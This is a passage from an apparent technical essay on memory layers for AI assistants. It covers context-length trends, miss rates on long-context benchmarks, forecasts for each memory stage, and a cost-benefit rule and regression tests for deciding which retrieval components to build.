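The trend in usable length is much less certain than the trend in context window size. Epoch AI's fit implies that usable length grows 3,000-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold. The individual estimates are also noisy: two entries for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both dated 25 March, differ by a factor of nine. Fiction.liveBench stops at 192,000 tokens, so the figure of 876,930 is partly an extrapolation.

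Usable length is much shorter on harder tasks. With eight needles instead of two, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only on inputs of 8,000 tokens. The two tests agreed only moderately. On a logarithmic scale, a model's usable length on one test accounted for 37% of the variation on the other (R² = 0.37). If two long-context tests agree no better than this, a general capability score is unlikely to predict every kind of miss. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for how well overall capability predicts miss rates.

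Since then, growth in context windows has slowed sharply. Thirtyfold annual growth would have turned the million-token windows of mid-2025 into 30-million-token windows by mid-2026. Instead, Epoch AI gives maximums of 1.05 million tokens for the GPT-5.6 models and 1 million for Claude. Gemini 1.5 Pro already had a two-million-token window in May 2024. Growth has likely slowed because, as Epoch AI warns in a separate analysis, much longer inputs will be prohibitively slow or expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms.

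Models have meanwhile become better at using the windows they have. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% with eight needles on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro's usable length 15 months earlier was 8,000 tokens. Usable length therefore grew at least 60-fold, if the two versions of the test are comparable. But once it reaches the end of the window, it can't grow any further, and progress has to mean fewer errors at the same length, which Epoch AI's trend doesn't measure.

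### Why a high average is not reliability

If an assistant needs n facts to do a job and finds each one independently with probability p, it finds all of them with probability pⁿ.

| Facts needed | 95% found on average | 99% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 8% | 61% | 95% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 13% | 82% |

When a job depends on 50 facts, raising an assistant's chance of catching each fact from 99% to 99.9% reduces the share of jobs on which it misses something from two in five to one in twenty. Small improvements on a benchmark can therefore matter a great deal to users.

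Longer tasks can cancel out the gains from a better model. If a new model cuts the miss rate from 1% to 0.5%, and people respond by giving it tasks that need 100 facts instead of 50, it will find all of them only 61% of the time, the same as before.

The two kinds of score can differ widely on GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks from fields such as law, insurance and healthcare, with 4,592 pages of PDFs and 1,275 criteria written by experts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, reports results from two runs. In Surge AI's run, Fable 5 met every criterion on 29.8% of tasks. In Anthropic's run, Mythos 5 met 72.7% of individual criteria.

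The gap between those figures is approximate because the harnesses differed. For example, Anthropic shortened files that were too large for its service, whereas Surge AI left them out. Anthropic also couldn't reproduce Surge AI's scores and got lower ones on both measures. Surge AI's first results avoid this problem by giving both measures for the same run, in which GPT-5.5 met 76.76% of criteria but got everything right on only 25% of tasks.

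These figures can also be used to test the assumption that failures are independent. The tasks have an average of 12.75 criteria, so if failures were independent, GPT-5.5 would give a perfect answer only about 3.4% of the time (0.7676 to the power of 12.75). It actually did so about seven times as often. Some of the difference arises because tasks have different numbers of criteria, but it also suggests that failures cluster in the harder tasks. If misses in a memory system cluster too, more jobs will finish without a miss than the table implies, and users with hard jobs will get more than their share of the misses.

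A model can fail a GDP.pdf task even when it finds the relevant information. In an example from Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark*, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to say which types of Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a group of connective-tissue disorders, involve a particular gene. It met 10 of 11 criteria and failed because it listed a related condition as a separate type. Since it had found the information but misclassified it, treating every failure on the all-criteria score as missed context would overestimate how often models miss context.

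Tools made more difference on this test than a newer model did. Python and an image-cropping tool cut Mythos 5's failures by more than half, raising the share of criteria it met to 87.6%. Its predecessor, Mythos Preview, scored only about two points lower, both with and without the tools. Progress on the strict score has been steady but slow by recent standards. In Surge AI's runs, the best result rose from 25% before Fable 5's release in June to 35% in November. In Artificial Analysis's runs, it rose only from 33.2% in early September to 33.4% in late November.

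### Misses that nobody notices

A miss does less harm if the model detects that something is missing and reports it. AbsenceBench (Fu et al., 2025) tests a simple version of this skill. The model gets a complete text and a copy with parts deleted, and must list the deletions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, scored an F1 of only 69.6% on inputs averaging about 5,000 tokens. The researchers suspect the attention mechanism, because a deleted line leaves nothing for it to attend to.

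Noticing missing context is harder for an assistant with a memory, because it has no complete copy to compare with what it retrieves. It can notice that a note about allergies is missing only if it expects there to be one. More knowledge should help, because a model that knows allergies matter when recommending food can ask the user about them even when the search returns nothing.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2024) looked at what models do when the retrieved text isn't enough to answer the question. Large models of the time, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did well when the text was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of declining when it wasn't. Smaller models often answered wrongly or declined even with sufficient text. The more capable models therefore made better use of good retrieval but didn't reliably notice bad retrieval. Using an estimate of sufficiency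 to decide when to answer led to a 2–10% increase in the share of given answers that were correct.

Both studies used models that are now old. MLCR-AA provides newer but indirect evidence. An answer passes only if it is complete and does not contradict the medical record. GPT-6.2 Sol had the highest accuracy score, 98.9%, so it rarely contradicted the record. But its overall pass rate was at most 41.7%, so most of its failures were omissions. An insurance assessor reading an incomplete answer would see a list of correct statements and could easily assume nothing was missing.

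Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a different weakness. It gave complete answers most often (64.8%), but only 41.7% of its answers passed, so about 23% were complete but contained a contradiction. Neither result measures how often the models warned that they might have left something out. Surge AI describes one case with no such warning, in which models overlooked hail damage visible in photographs and presented their conclusions in a neat, confident table.

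### Reasons to expect faster progress

Most forecasters have underestimated recent AI progress, which is a reason for caution in predicting that these weaknesses will last. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Experts in forecasting world events and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI researchers came closer but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

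Todd's forecasts were bolder than most, but he expected models to reach only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected models to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. Todd says he erred because he was unsure that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and because he didn't fully appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a test can take as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

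Some groups of forecasters did better. In Epoch AI's survey of predictions for 2025, the median was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% predicted, 40.7% actual) and about 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use. The one large error was on Cybench, a security test, where the median was 20 points too low.

Surge AI's newer tests are more relevant to missed context than those forecasts, which didn't address it. In its healthcare and finance tests, agents work through long assignments and often have to decide for themselves what needs doing. Its spreadsheet test requires agents to follow evidence across a workbook. The table compares older and newer models from three companies.

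| Models | Healthcare | Finance | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 → Sonnet 5.5 | 2.8% → 34.0% | 4.5% → 40.5% | 16.9% → 29.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol → GPT-6.1 Sol | 7.2% → 25.2% | 19.5% → 33.5% | 17.1% → 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 4 Argon | 0.4% → 23.6% | 0.3% → 30.5% | 10.3% → 38.3% |

These are big jumps, so it is risky to treat any current score as a ceiling. An agent can improve on such work by planning or calculating better while overlooking as much as before. But an agent that scores close to zero because it doesn't know what to look for can't reach 30% without also getting better at knowing what to look for.

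### Reasons for caution

Test designers usually replace a test that models have mastered with one that they fail. Leading models scored near the top of the scale on GPQA Diamond, but only about a third of the way up on GDP.pdf, which replaced it in the Artificial Analysis index. The best score on Surge AI's test of whether agents can follow a 100-page company handbook is 52.3%. In Surge AI's tax test, which has 1,789 files across 50 assignments, agents must also spot issues that the client may have overlooked, and the best model passes 10.8% of attempts. These low scores show that near-perfect scores on old tests didn't carry over to harder work, but they don't show that progress has slowed, because test designers choose tasks that current models do poorly on.

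An agent that works for three hours builds up more context that it could overlook than one that works for ten minutes. In *Context rot*, Timothy B. Lee (2025) suggested that this could hold back progress towards longer tasks. It hadn't done so by April. That month, the length of task that models complete 80% of the time passed three hours, well ahead of most forecasts, though they still fail one in five tasks of that length.

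The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model still sometimes ignores key instructions. An instruction is much easier to recognise as relevant than a remark about peanuts in an old email, so a model that sometimes ignores instructions will probably sometimes ignore such a remark too.

On balance, past gains suggest that average miss rates will keep falling quickly wherever companies can train for the skill and measure it. We can't predict from those gains when misses will become rare enough for people to stop checking, because there is no published trend for that.

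### A forecast for each stage

The five stages of the memory chain depend on models to different degrees, so they need separate forecasts. The forecasts below are for the end of 2027, and the probabilities are judgements based on the evidence so far.

| Stage | Forecast | Probability | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | Repeated summaries still lose at least 10% of decisions mentioned once in passing | 75% | A system that keeps only summaries retains over 90% after three rounds |
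| Searched for | Models search their memory less often when a request contains no hint of the past | 65% | Equal search rates on matched requests with and without a hint |
| Returned | The best agent sees over 85% of the supporting documents on BrowseComp-Plus using keyword search | 75% | No agent gets past 85% |
| Found in the window | Models from at least three companies score over 95% with eight needles at close to a million tokens | 85% | Fewer than three companies' models do so |
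| Used correctly | The best model acts on over 90% of the user preferences it can recall | 75% | The best model stays at 90% or below on the test by Feng and colleagues |

The limit on saving is the hardest to overcome, because no model can know for certain what a user will ask later. In Zahn and Chana's experiment, 46% of decisions mentioned in passing remained after three rounds of summarization. Better models should improve on that considerably, especially if the summaries can be longer. To get past 90%, however, they would have to keep nearly everything, which would defeat the purpose of a summary.

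The forecast for searching is the least certain. Training or a line in the instructions could quickly change how often a model searches, but a request to book for four people still gives it little reason to look anything up. Capability alone hasn't solved this. Anthropic's list of Mythos 5's shortcomings compared with human researchers includes a case in which the model risked disrupting a meeting without checking its memory, which contained a solution.

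The forecast for the returned stage starts from GPT-5.5. In the experiments by Hsu and colleagues, the search results shown to it included 73.6% of the supporting documents. More capable models should raise that share by writing better queries and reading further down the results. This forecast applies only to agents that write their own queries and search repeatedly, not to software that runs one fixed search per request.

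Extrapolation is safest for finding a stated fact, since companies know how to train for it and GPT-6 Astra has already passed the 95% mark. The main risk to the forecast is that companies stop caring about this kind of test. Claude Opus 4.7 got much worse at finding stated facts while improving at other things, and Anthropic has since moved to different long-context tests, so independent testers may have to supply the scores.

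Models have also improved quickly at using what they recall, from 16% of preferences for GPT-4o mini to about two-thirds for Claude 4.6 Sonnet. If the failure rate fell by the same proportion again, the best model would reach close to 90%. The remaining cases will be the hardest to fix, because in some of them two users with the same history want different things, as when a marathon runner asks for wine the night before the race.

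## What to build into a memory layer

A team building a restaurant assistant today could spend a month on software that picks out the ten most useful notes for its model to read, and next year's model might be able to pick them out unaided. If the team skips the work, the assistant could spend that year making bookings that ignore a customer's allergy. Developers disagree about which mistake is worse, and most of those who argue about it in public work for companies with a financial interest in the answer.

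### The case for building little

According to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough in each field came from general methods that used far more computation. Sutton names two such methods, search and learning, and concludes that researchers should build in ways of discovering things rather than what they have already discovered.

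Noam Brown, who researches reasoning at OpenAI, applied this lesson to harnesses in a June 2025 interview on the Latent Space podcast, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. He called them a crutch that would eventually be "washed away by scale". Developers used to chain many calls to GPT-4o to make it work through a problem. Reasoning models then did the same from a single question, and in many ways did it better. Brown accepted that a harness can be worth building if it helps now, but advised developers against spending six months on something they might throw out six months later.

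Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's Claude Code, said on the same podcast, in Latent Space's *Claude Code*, that he would once have favoured storing knowledge as a graph of linked facts, but had come to feel that "everything is the model". He expected a model with the right tools to organise its own store. In The Light Cone's *inside claude code with its creator boris cherny*, from February 2026, he estimated that scaffolding improves performance by perhaps 10–20%, and said that the next model wipes out this gain. He suggests deleting a model's instruction file if it has grown long, and putting lines back only when the model goes wrong. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that the team had recently cut Claude Code's standing instructions by 80%.

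Scaffolding built for an older model can also do harm with a newer one. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Anthropic built context resets for Sonnet 4.5 that, with Opus 4.5, only added delay and sometimes wrongly discarded cached context. Moving a rigid harness to a new model can take weeks or months. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* warns that teams who treat their harness as permanent will spend a year removing it.

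Brown's and Cherny's employers sell access to models, so they benefit when developers rely on the model instead of another company's software. Some of the evidence is also informal. Early versions of Claude Code used RAG (retrieval-augmented generation), which fetches text from an index and gives it to a model. Cherny said that letting the model search the files itself worked better "by a lot", but that the team judged this mostly on "vibes". He also preferred this approach for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as the work of keeping an index secure.

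Sutton's lesson applies to only part of a memory layer. His examples are all ways of solving problems, but a memory layer also stores facts that no amount of computation can derive, such as a user's peanut allergy. Brown similarly pointed out that a model that doesn't know someone's date of birth, and can't look it up, won't find it by thinking for longer. Sutton's lesson does count against a fixed theory of which facts matter, such as the Mem0 instructions that call for stories about hobbies, careers and milestones.

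### The case for lasting stores

Harrison Chase works for LangChain, which sells tools for building agents. In *Your harness, your memory*, Chase (2026) agrees that developers no longer need much of the scaffolding they wrote in 2023, but says other kinds have replaced it. He points out that leaked source code for Claude Code ran to 512,000 lines, so even a leading model developer invests heavily in the software around its model. The figure doesn't show how long any of that code lasts. Cherny told The Light Cone that no part of Claude Code had been around six months earlier. Both men can be right if the codebase stays large while its parts keep changing.

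Chase's email assistant had been learning his preferences for months when someone accidentally deleted it. He made another from the same template, found it much worse, and had to teach it his preferences and tone again. This is only one anecdote, but both assistants used the same template, and the main difference was the missing memory.

Du argues that a longer context window lets a model work with more information at once, but doesn't keep that information between sessions, delete it on request or control who can see it. Du's survey also cites MemoryArena as showing that task completion falls from over 80% to about 45% when a long context replaces an active memory system. That figure is less well supported than the argument, because in the MemoryArena results described earlier, GPT-5 mini completed more shopping steps with the full history than with Mem0.

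People who expect memory to last disagree about where it belongs. Chase quotes Sarah Wooders, chief technology officer of the memory company Letta, who says adding memory to a harness as a plug-in is "like asking to plug driving into a car". The harness already determines which files to load and what survives compaction, so a separate memory product controls only part of the model's memory. Chase thinks separate products may make sense once developers settle on common designs. He has a commercial interest in the question because he sells the alternative, an open harness with its own memory.

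The argument about RAG is narrower than its slogans suggest. In *why i stopped using rag for coding agents and you should too* (2025), Nik, from the coding-agent company Cline, objects to searching code by embeddings. He calls himself "actively anti-RAG", but his agents still explore the code directly. *Q: Is RAG dead?*, a page on the developer Hamel Husain's site, makes the same distinction and concludes that developers have to decide how to retrieve, not whether to.

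Companies that sell search databases reply that exploring files wastes effort. Zilliz's *Why I’m Against Claude Code’s Grep-Only Retrieval?* objects to the number of tokens it uses. AI Engineer (2026) reports a talk by Kuba Rogut, an employee of another such company, who describes embeddings as cached computation. An agent that explores the same project every morning repeats work that an index does once. Rogut illustrated this with example runs, not a controlled comparison, but the reasoning is sound. Even a model that searched perfectly would benefit from an index if it searched the same material often enough.

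### Which parts depend on the model

The two camps are mostly talking about different parts of a memory layer. Some parts make up for a reader's weaknesses, some involve judgement that a model can take over, and some do work that no reader could do.

| Part | Why it exists | As models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Chunk ordering | Readers overlook text in some positions | Becomes unnecessary |
| Reranking | Irrelevant notes mislead readers | Matters less for accuracy, but still saves money |
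| Forced summaries | Readers do worse on long inputs | Needed only when the history won't fit or costs too much |
| Query writing and note-taking | Something has to judge what matters | Passes to the model |
| Persistence across sessions | Models carry nothing over | Stays |
| Deletion and access rights | People have claims over their information | Stays |
| Provenance and audit | People need to check what the system knew and did | Stays |

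Chunk ordering puts the best notes where the model is least likely to miss them. It is the least promising technique in the long run, because position effects differ between models and have faded in newer ones.

The case for including reranking is less clear. Arjmandi's experiments suggest that strong models gain little when software removes irrelevant text, so reranking should matter less for accuracy as models improve. It will stay useful for longer as a way to save money. At GPT-6 Astra's launch prices, reading all 300 passages that go into Vuong and colleagues' reranker could cost about $6 per search, compared with 10 cents for the ten it selects.

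Software that summarises on a fixed schedule, even when the context window isn't full, compensates for a model that handles long inputs badly. A better model removes the need for the schedule, but the ability to summarise will remain useful because a history can still outgrow the window.

The model can write its own search queries, since stronger models have found far more of the evidence than weaker ones with the same search engine. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could write code to filter its search results before reading them. Giving Sonnet 4.5 a folder for notes raised its score on BrowseComp-Plus from 60.4% to 67.2%. Garg and colleagues found little benefit from putting stronger models inside fixed memory designs, so a team may have to let the model decide how to organise its notes as well as what to write in them.

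The remaining parts don't depend on the model's skill as a reader. Persistence is the simplest, since a model can't recall last month's conversation unless something stored it. Deletion takes more work. Du notes that it has to reach search indexes and backups as well as the main store. It also has to reach summaries. If Ana deletes the conversation about her grandfather's hearing aid, the software can correct the notes based on it only if it recorded which messages they came from. Even a more capable model can't reconstruct that record, called provenance, from a note that reads "prefers quiet restaurants".

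Better models strengthen the case for enforcing access rights in software. Suppose a family shares an assistant, and a search during the father's session returns his daughter's medical note. A more capable model is more likely to notice the note and use it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar problem with security credentials. Giving an agent credentials with narrow powers relies on the model not being able to do much with them, which becomes less certain as models improve. Anthropic's engineers instead put the credentials where code written by the model can't reach them. Similarly, before a search begins, a memory layer can exclude notes that the user has no right to see.

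According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, a developer can reconstruct a whole run from its session log. The log shows what text the model received, but not which parts of it affected the answer. Cherny has suggested that people might one day audit a model directly by examining its internal workings, though his interviewer on Latent Space doubted that such methods could yet pick out individual facts from the context.

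### When a temporary part is worth building

Brown's advice about six months of work can be written as a rule. Let E be the number of errors a part avoids per month, c the cost of each error, and T the number of months until models make the part unnecessary. Let B be the cost of building and later removing it, and m its monthly upkeep. The part is worth building if

E × c × T > B + m × T

When the monthly saving exceeds the upkeep, this is the same as

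T > B / (E × c − m)

The table applies the rule to three parts of an invented restaurant assistant, with each error costing $15. In the short forecast, new models make all three unnecessary after 6 months, and in the long forecast after 24.

| Part | Errors avoided per month | Cost to build and remove | Monthly upkeep | Net result, 6 months | Net result, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk ordering | 5 | $200 | $10 | +$190 | +$1,360 |
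| Reranker | 40 | $4,000 | $200 | −$1,600 | +$5,600 |
| Custom summariser | 60 | $15,000 | $500 | −$12,600 | −$5,400 |

Chunk ordering has the weakest prospects of the three, but it is cheap enough to be worth building under either forecast. The summariser avoids the most errors but loses money under both. Only the decision about the reranker depends on the forecast. It breaks even after ten months, so the team only has to predict whether readers will need it for longer than that.

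These results assume that a part stays fully useful until it suddenly becomes useless. If the reranker's benefit shrinks steadily to nothing over 24 months, it avoids half as many errors, and the long forecast changes from a gain of $5,600 to a loss of $1,600. A team that expects models to improve gradually should be slower to build than the simple rule suggests.

Rare, serious errors strengthen the case for building the reranker. If it prevents one allergic reaction every hundred months, and each reaction would cost $100,000, it saves another $1,000 a month on average and is worth building even on the short forecast. A team can't measure such a low rate from a few months of bookings, so the decision depends partly on how cautious the team wants to be.

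The decision to keep a store is the same under both forecasts, because no new model makes the store unnecessary and T is the life of the product. Deletion and access rights don't depend on the calculation, because a team owes them to its users whether or not they save money.

A part can also become useful again if a new model gets worse at something, as Claude Opus 4.7 did at lookup, so it is safer to switch a part off for one or two model releases before deleting its code.

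### A test for each new model

A team can estimate E only by measuring where its own system fails. Du recommends regression tests for memory, in which the team labels realistic requests with the memories the search should return. The team can then rerun the tests whenever it changes the model, the embeddings or the rules for saving memories. If the labels also include the right answer and the original passages that support it, five runs are enough to locate most failures.

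The team first runs the old reader with the current search, then replaces only the reader. Next it keeps the new reader and replaces the search. In the fourth run, it skips the search and gives the new reader the correct passages from the original conversations. In the fifth, it gives the new reader the full history. The table shows invented percentages of correct answers for three assistants that all began at 68%.

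| Reader | What it receives | Restaurant assistant | Travel assistant | Shopping assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Current search | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| New | Current search | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| New | Different search | 84 | 71 | 70 |
| New | Correct passages | 93 | 74 | 93 |
| New | Full history | 80 | 66 | 91 |

The new reader barely helped any of them, but for different reasons. The restaurant assistant has a search problem. Changing the search method adds 14 points, more than giving the reader the full history would.

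The travel assistant scores 74% even when given the correct passages, so a perfect search would add four points to its current score. The reader is given the facts but doesn't use them properly. The team could try clearer instructions, a different reader or ordinary code for steps such as adding up prices. It should also check the labels that mark which passages are correct, because if they leave out a passage the reader needs, the error would look like the reader's.

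The shopping assistant does well with the full history and badly with both searches. The facts were in the conversations but probably never reached the memory store, or reached it without an important detail. The team can check by looking up a few of the missing facts in the store. If they are there and intact, both searches are failing to find them.

The same requests can show which compensating parts the new reader still needs. Anthropic advises developers to ask "what can I stop doing?" each time models improve. Cherny's method of deleting everything and starting again suits a page of instructions because the page is easy to restore. The Anthropic engineer described earlier had more success removing components from a coding harness one at a time.

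A small difference in score between two readers means little. With 200 requests, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way, and a rise from 68% to 70% is a net gain of four answers. The team learns more by comparing the readers request by request. If a new reader fixes ten answers and breaks six, the six are worth a closer look, especially if one involves an allergy.

The choice of test requests matters as much as their number. A useful set includes some that don't refer to the past, such as "Book a table for four", and some that depend on a detail mentioned in passing. It also needs requests for which no memory is relevant, or a system that brings up everything it has stored will look better than it is.

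The main objection to the test is the labour of reading old conversations, with the users' permission, and deciding which facts should have mattered. Two careful people may disagree about those facts. Running the full-history condition with GPT-6 Astra on 200 separate histories of 900,000 tokens each would also cost $3,600 at launch prices, so a team might run it on a sample.

### Sensible defaults and their costs

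Even before a team has any test results, it makes sense to keep the original messages as well as the summaries, as Du recommends, because each round of summarising can lose details. Anthropic's hosted agents, for example, keep a permanent log outside the context window, and the harness can reread any part of it.

A complete log takes little storage, since someone who exchanges 5,000 tokens a day with an assistant produces about seven megabytes of text a year. The larger problems are that it contains every private remark the user made to the assistant, which makes a leak worse and deletion more important, and that it adds small talk to the search results. Searching the notes first, and the log only when the notes lack the answer, reduces the noise, but the model then has to detect when the notes are incomplete. When Salle and colleagues gave agents a file of their earlier history, the agents'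 results did not measurably improve.

If the rules for selecting context are replaceable, a team can change them when its forecasts about models turn out to be wrong. In Anthropic's design, the log only saves events and keeps them available, while separate code chooses what enters the context window. The engineers split the two because they couldn't predict what future models would need. The same split makes it easier to change supplier. Chase warns that when Codex compacts a session, it produces an encrypted summary that no other company's software can use. His company benefits from that worry, but any team can check whether it could still read its own memories after changing models. This approach takes extra engineering and may mean giving up useful features that work with only one supplier.

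Simple search is a good starting point, for a similar reason. Du suggests beginning with a context window and one searchable store, and adding more elaborate layers only when measurements show that they help. Having the model do the searching adds delay and uses more tokens, as Cherny acknowledges, but this matters much less for one person's notes than for a large archive.

Every saved note should carry its date and source. Du recommends preferring newer records to older ones, and the user's statements to the agent's inferences. But preferring the newest record can mislead, as with Ana's request for a steak, so it is better to show the reader dates and sources than to use them to decide which old notes to overwrite.

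Software can require the relevant facts before an action that is hard to undo, rather than rely on the model to look for them. Anthropic recommends giving such actions their own tools, so that the harness can check them or ask the user to confirm. A restaurant booking tool could have a required field for dietary needs, which would prompt a search for allergies even when the request mentions only a table for four. But designers have to think of each field in advance, and few would have thought of a grandfather's hearing aid. Too many fields would also make a quick request as tedious as filling in a form.

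Users can catch some of the remaining misses if they can see what the assistant consulted. Before confirming a booking, it might show: "Used: finishes work at eight on Fridays. Found nothing about allergies." A user with a peanut allergy would notice the problem. Developers can use a more detailed version, which Du calls a "memory diff", to see what changed in the store between two turns. A note that reached the model may still have had no effect on its answer, and the display could reveal something private to a person looking over the user's shoulder. People also stop reading notices that appear every time, so it is better to show them only for bookings, payments and other actions where a miss would have serious consequences.
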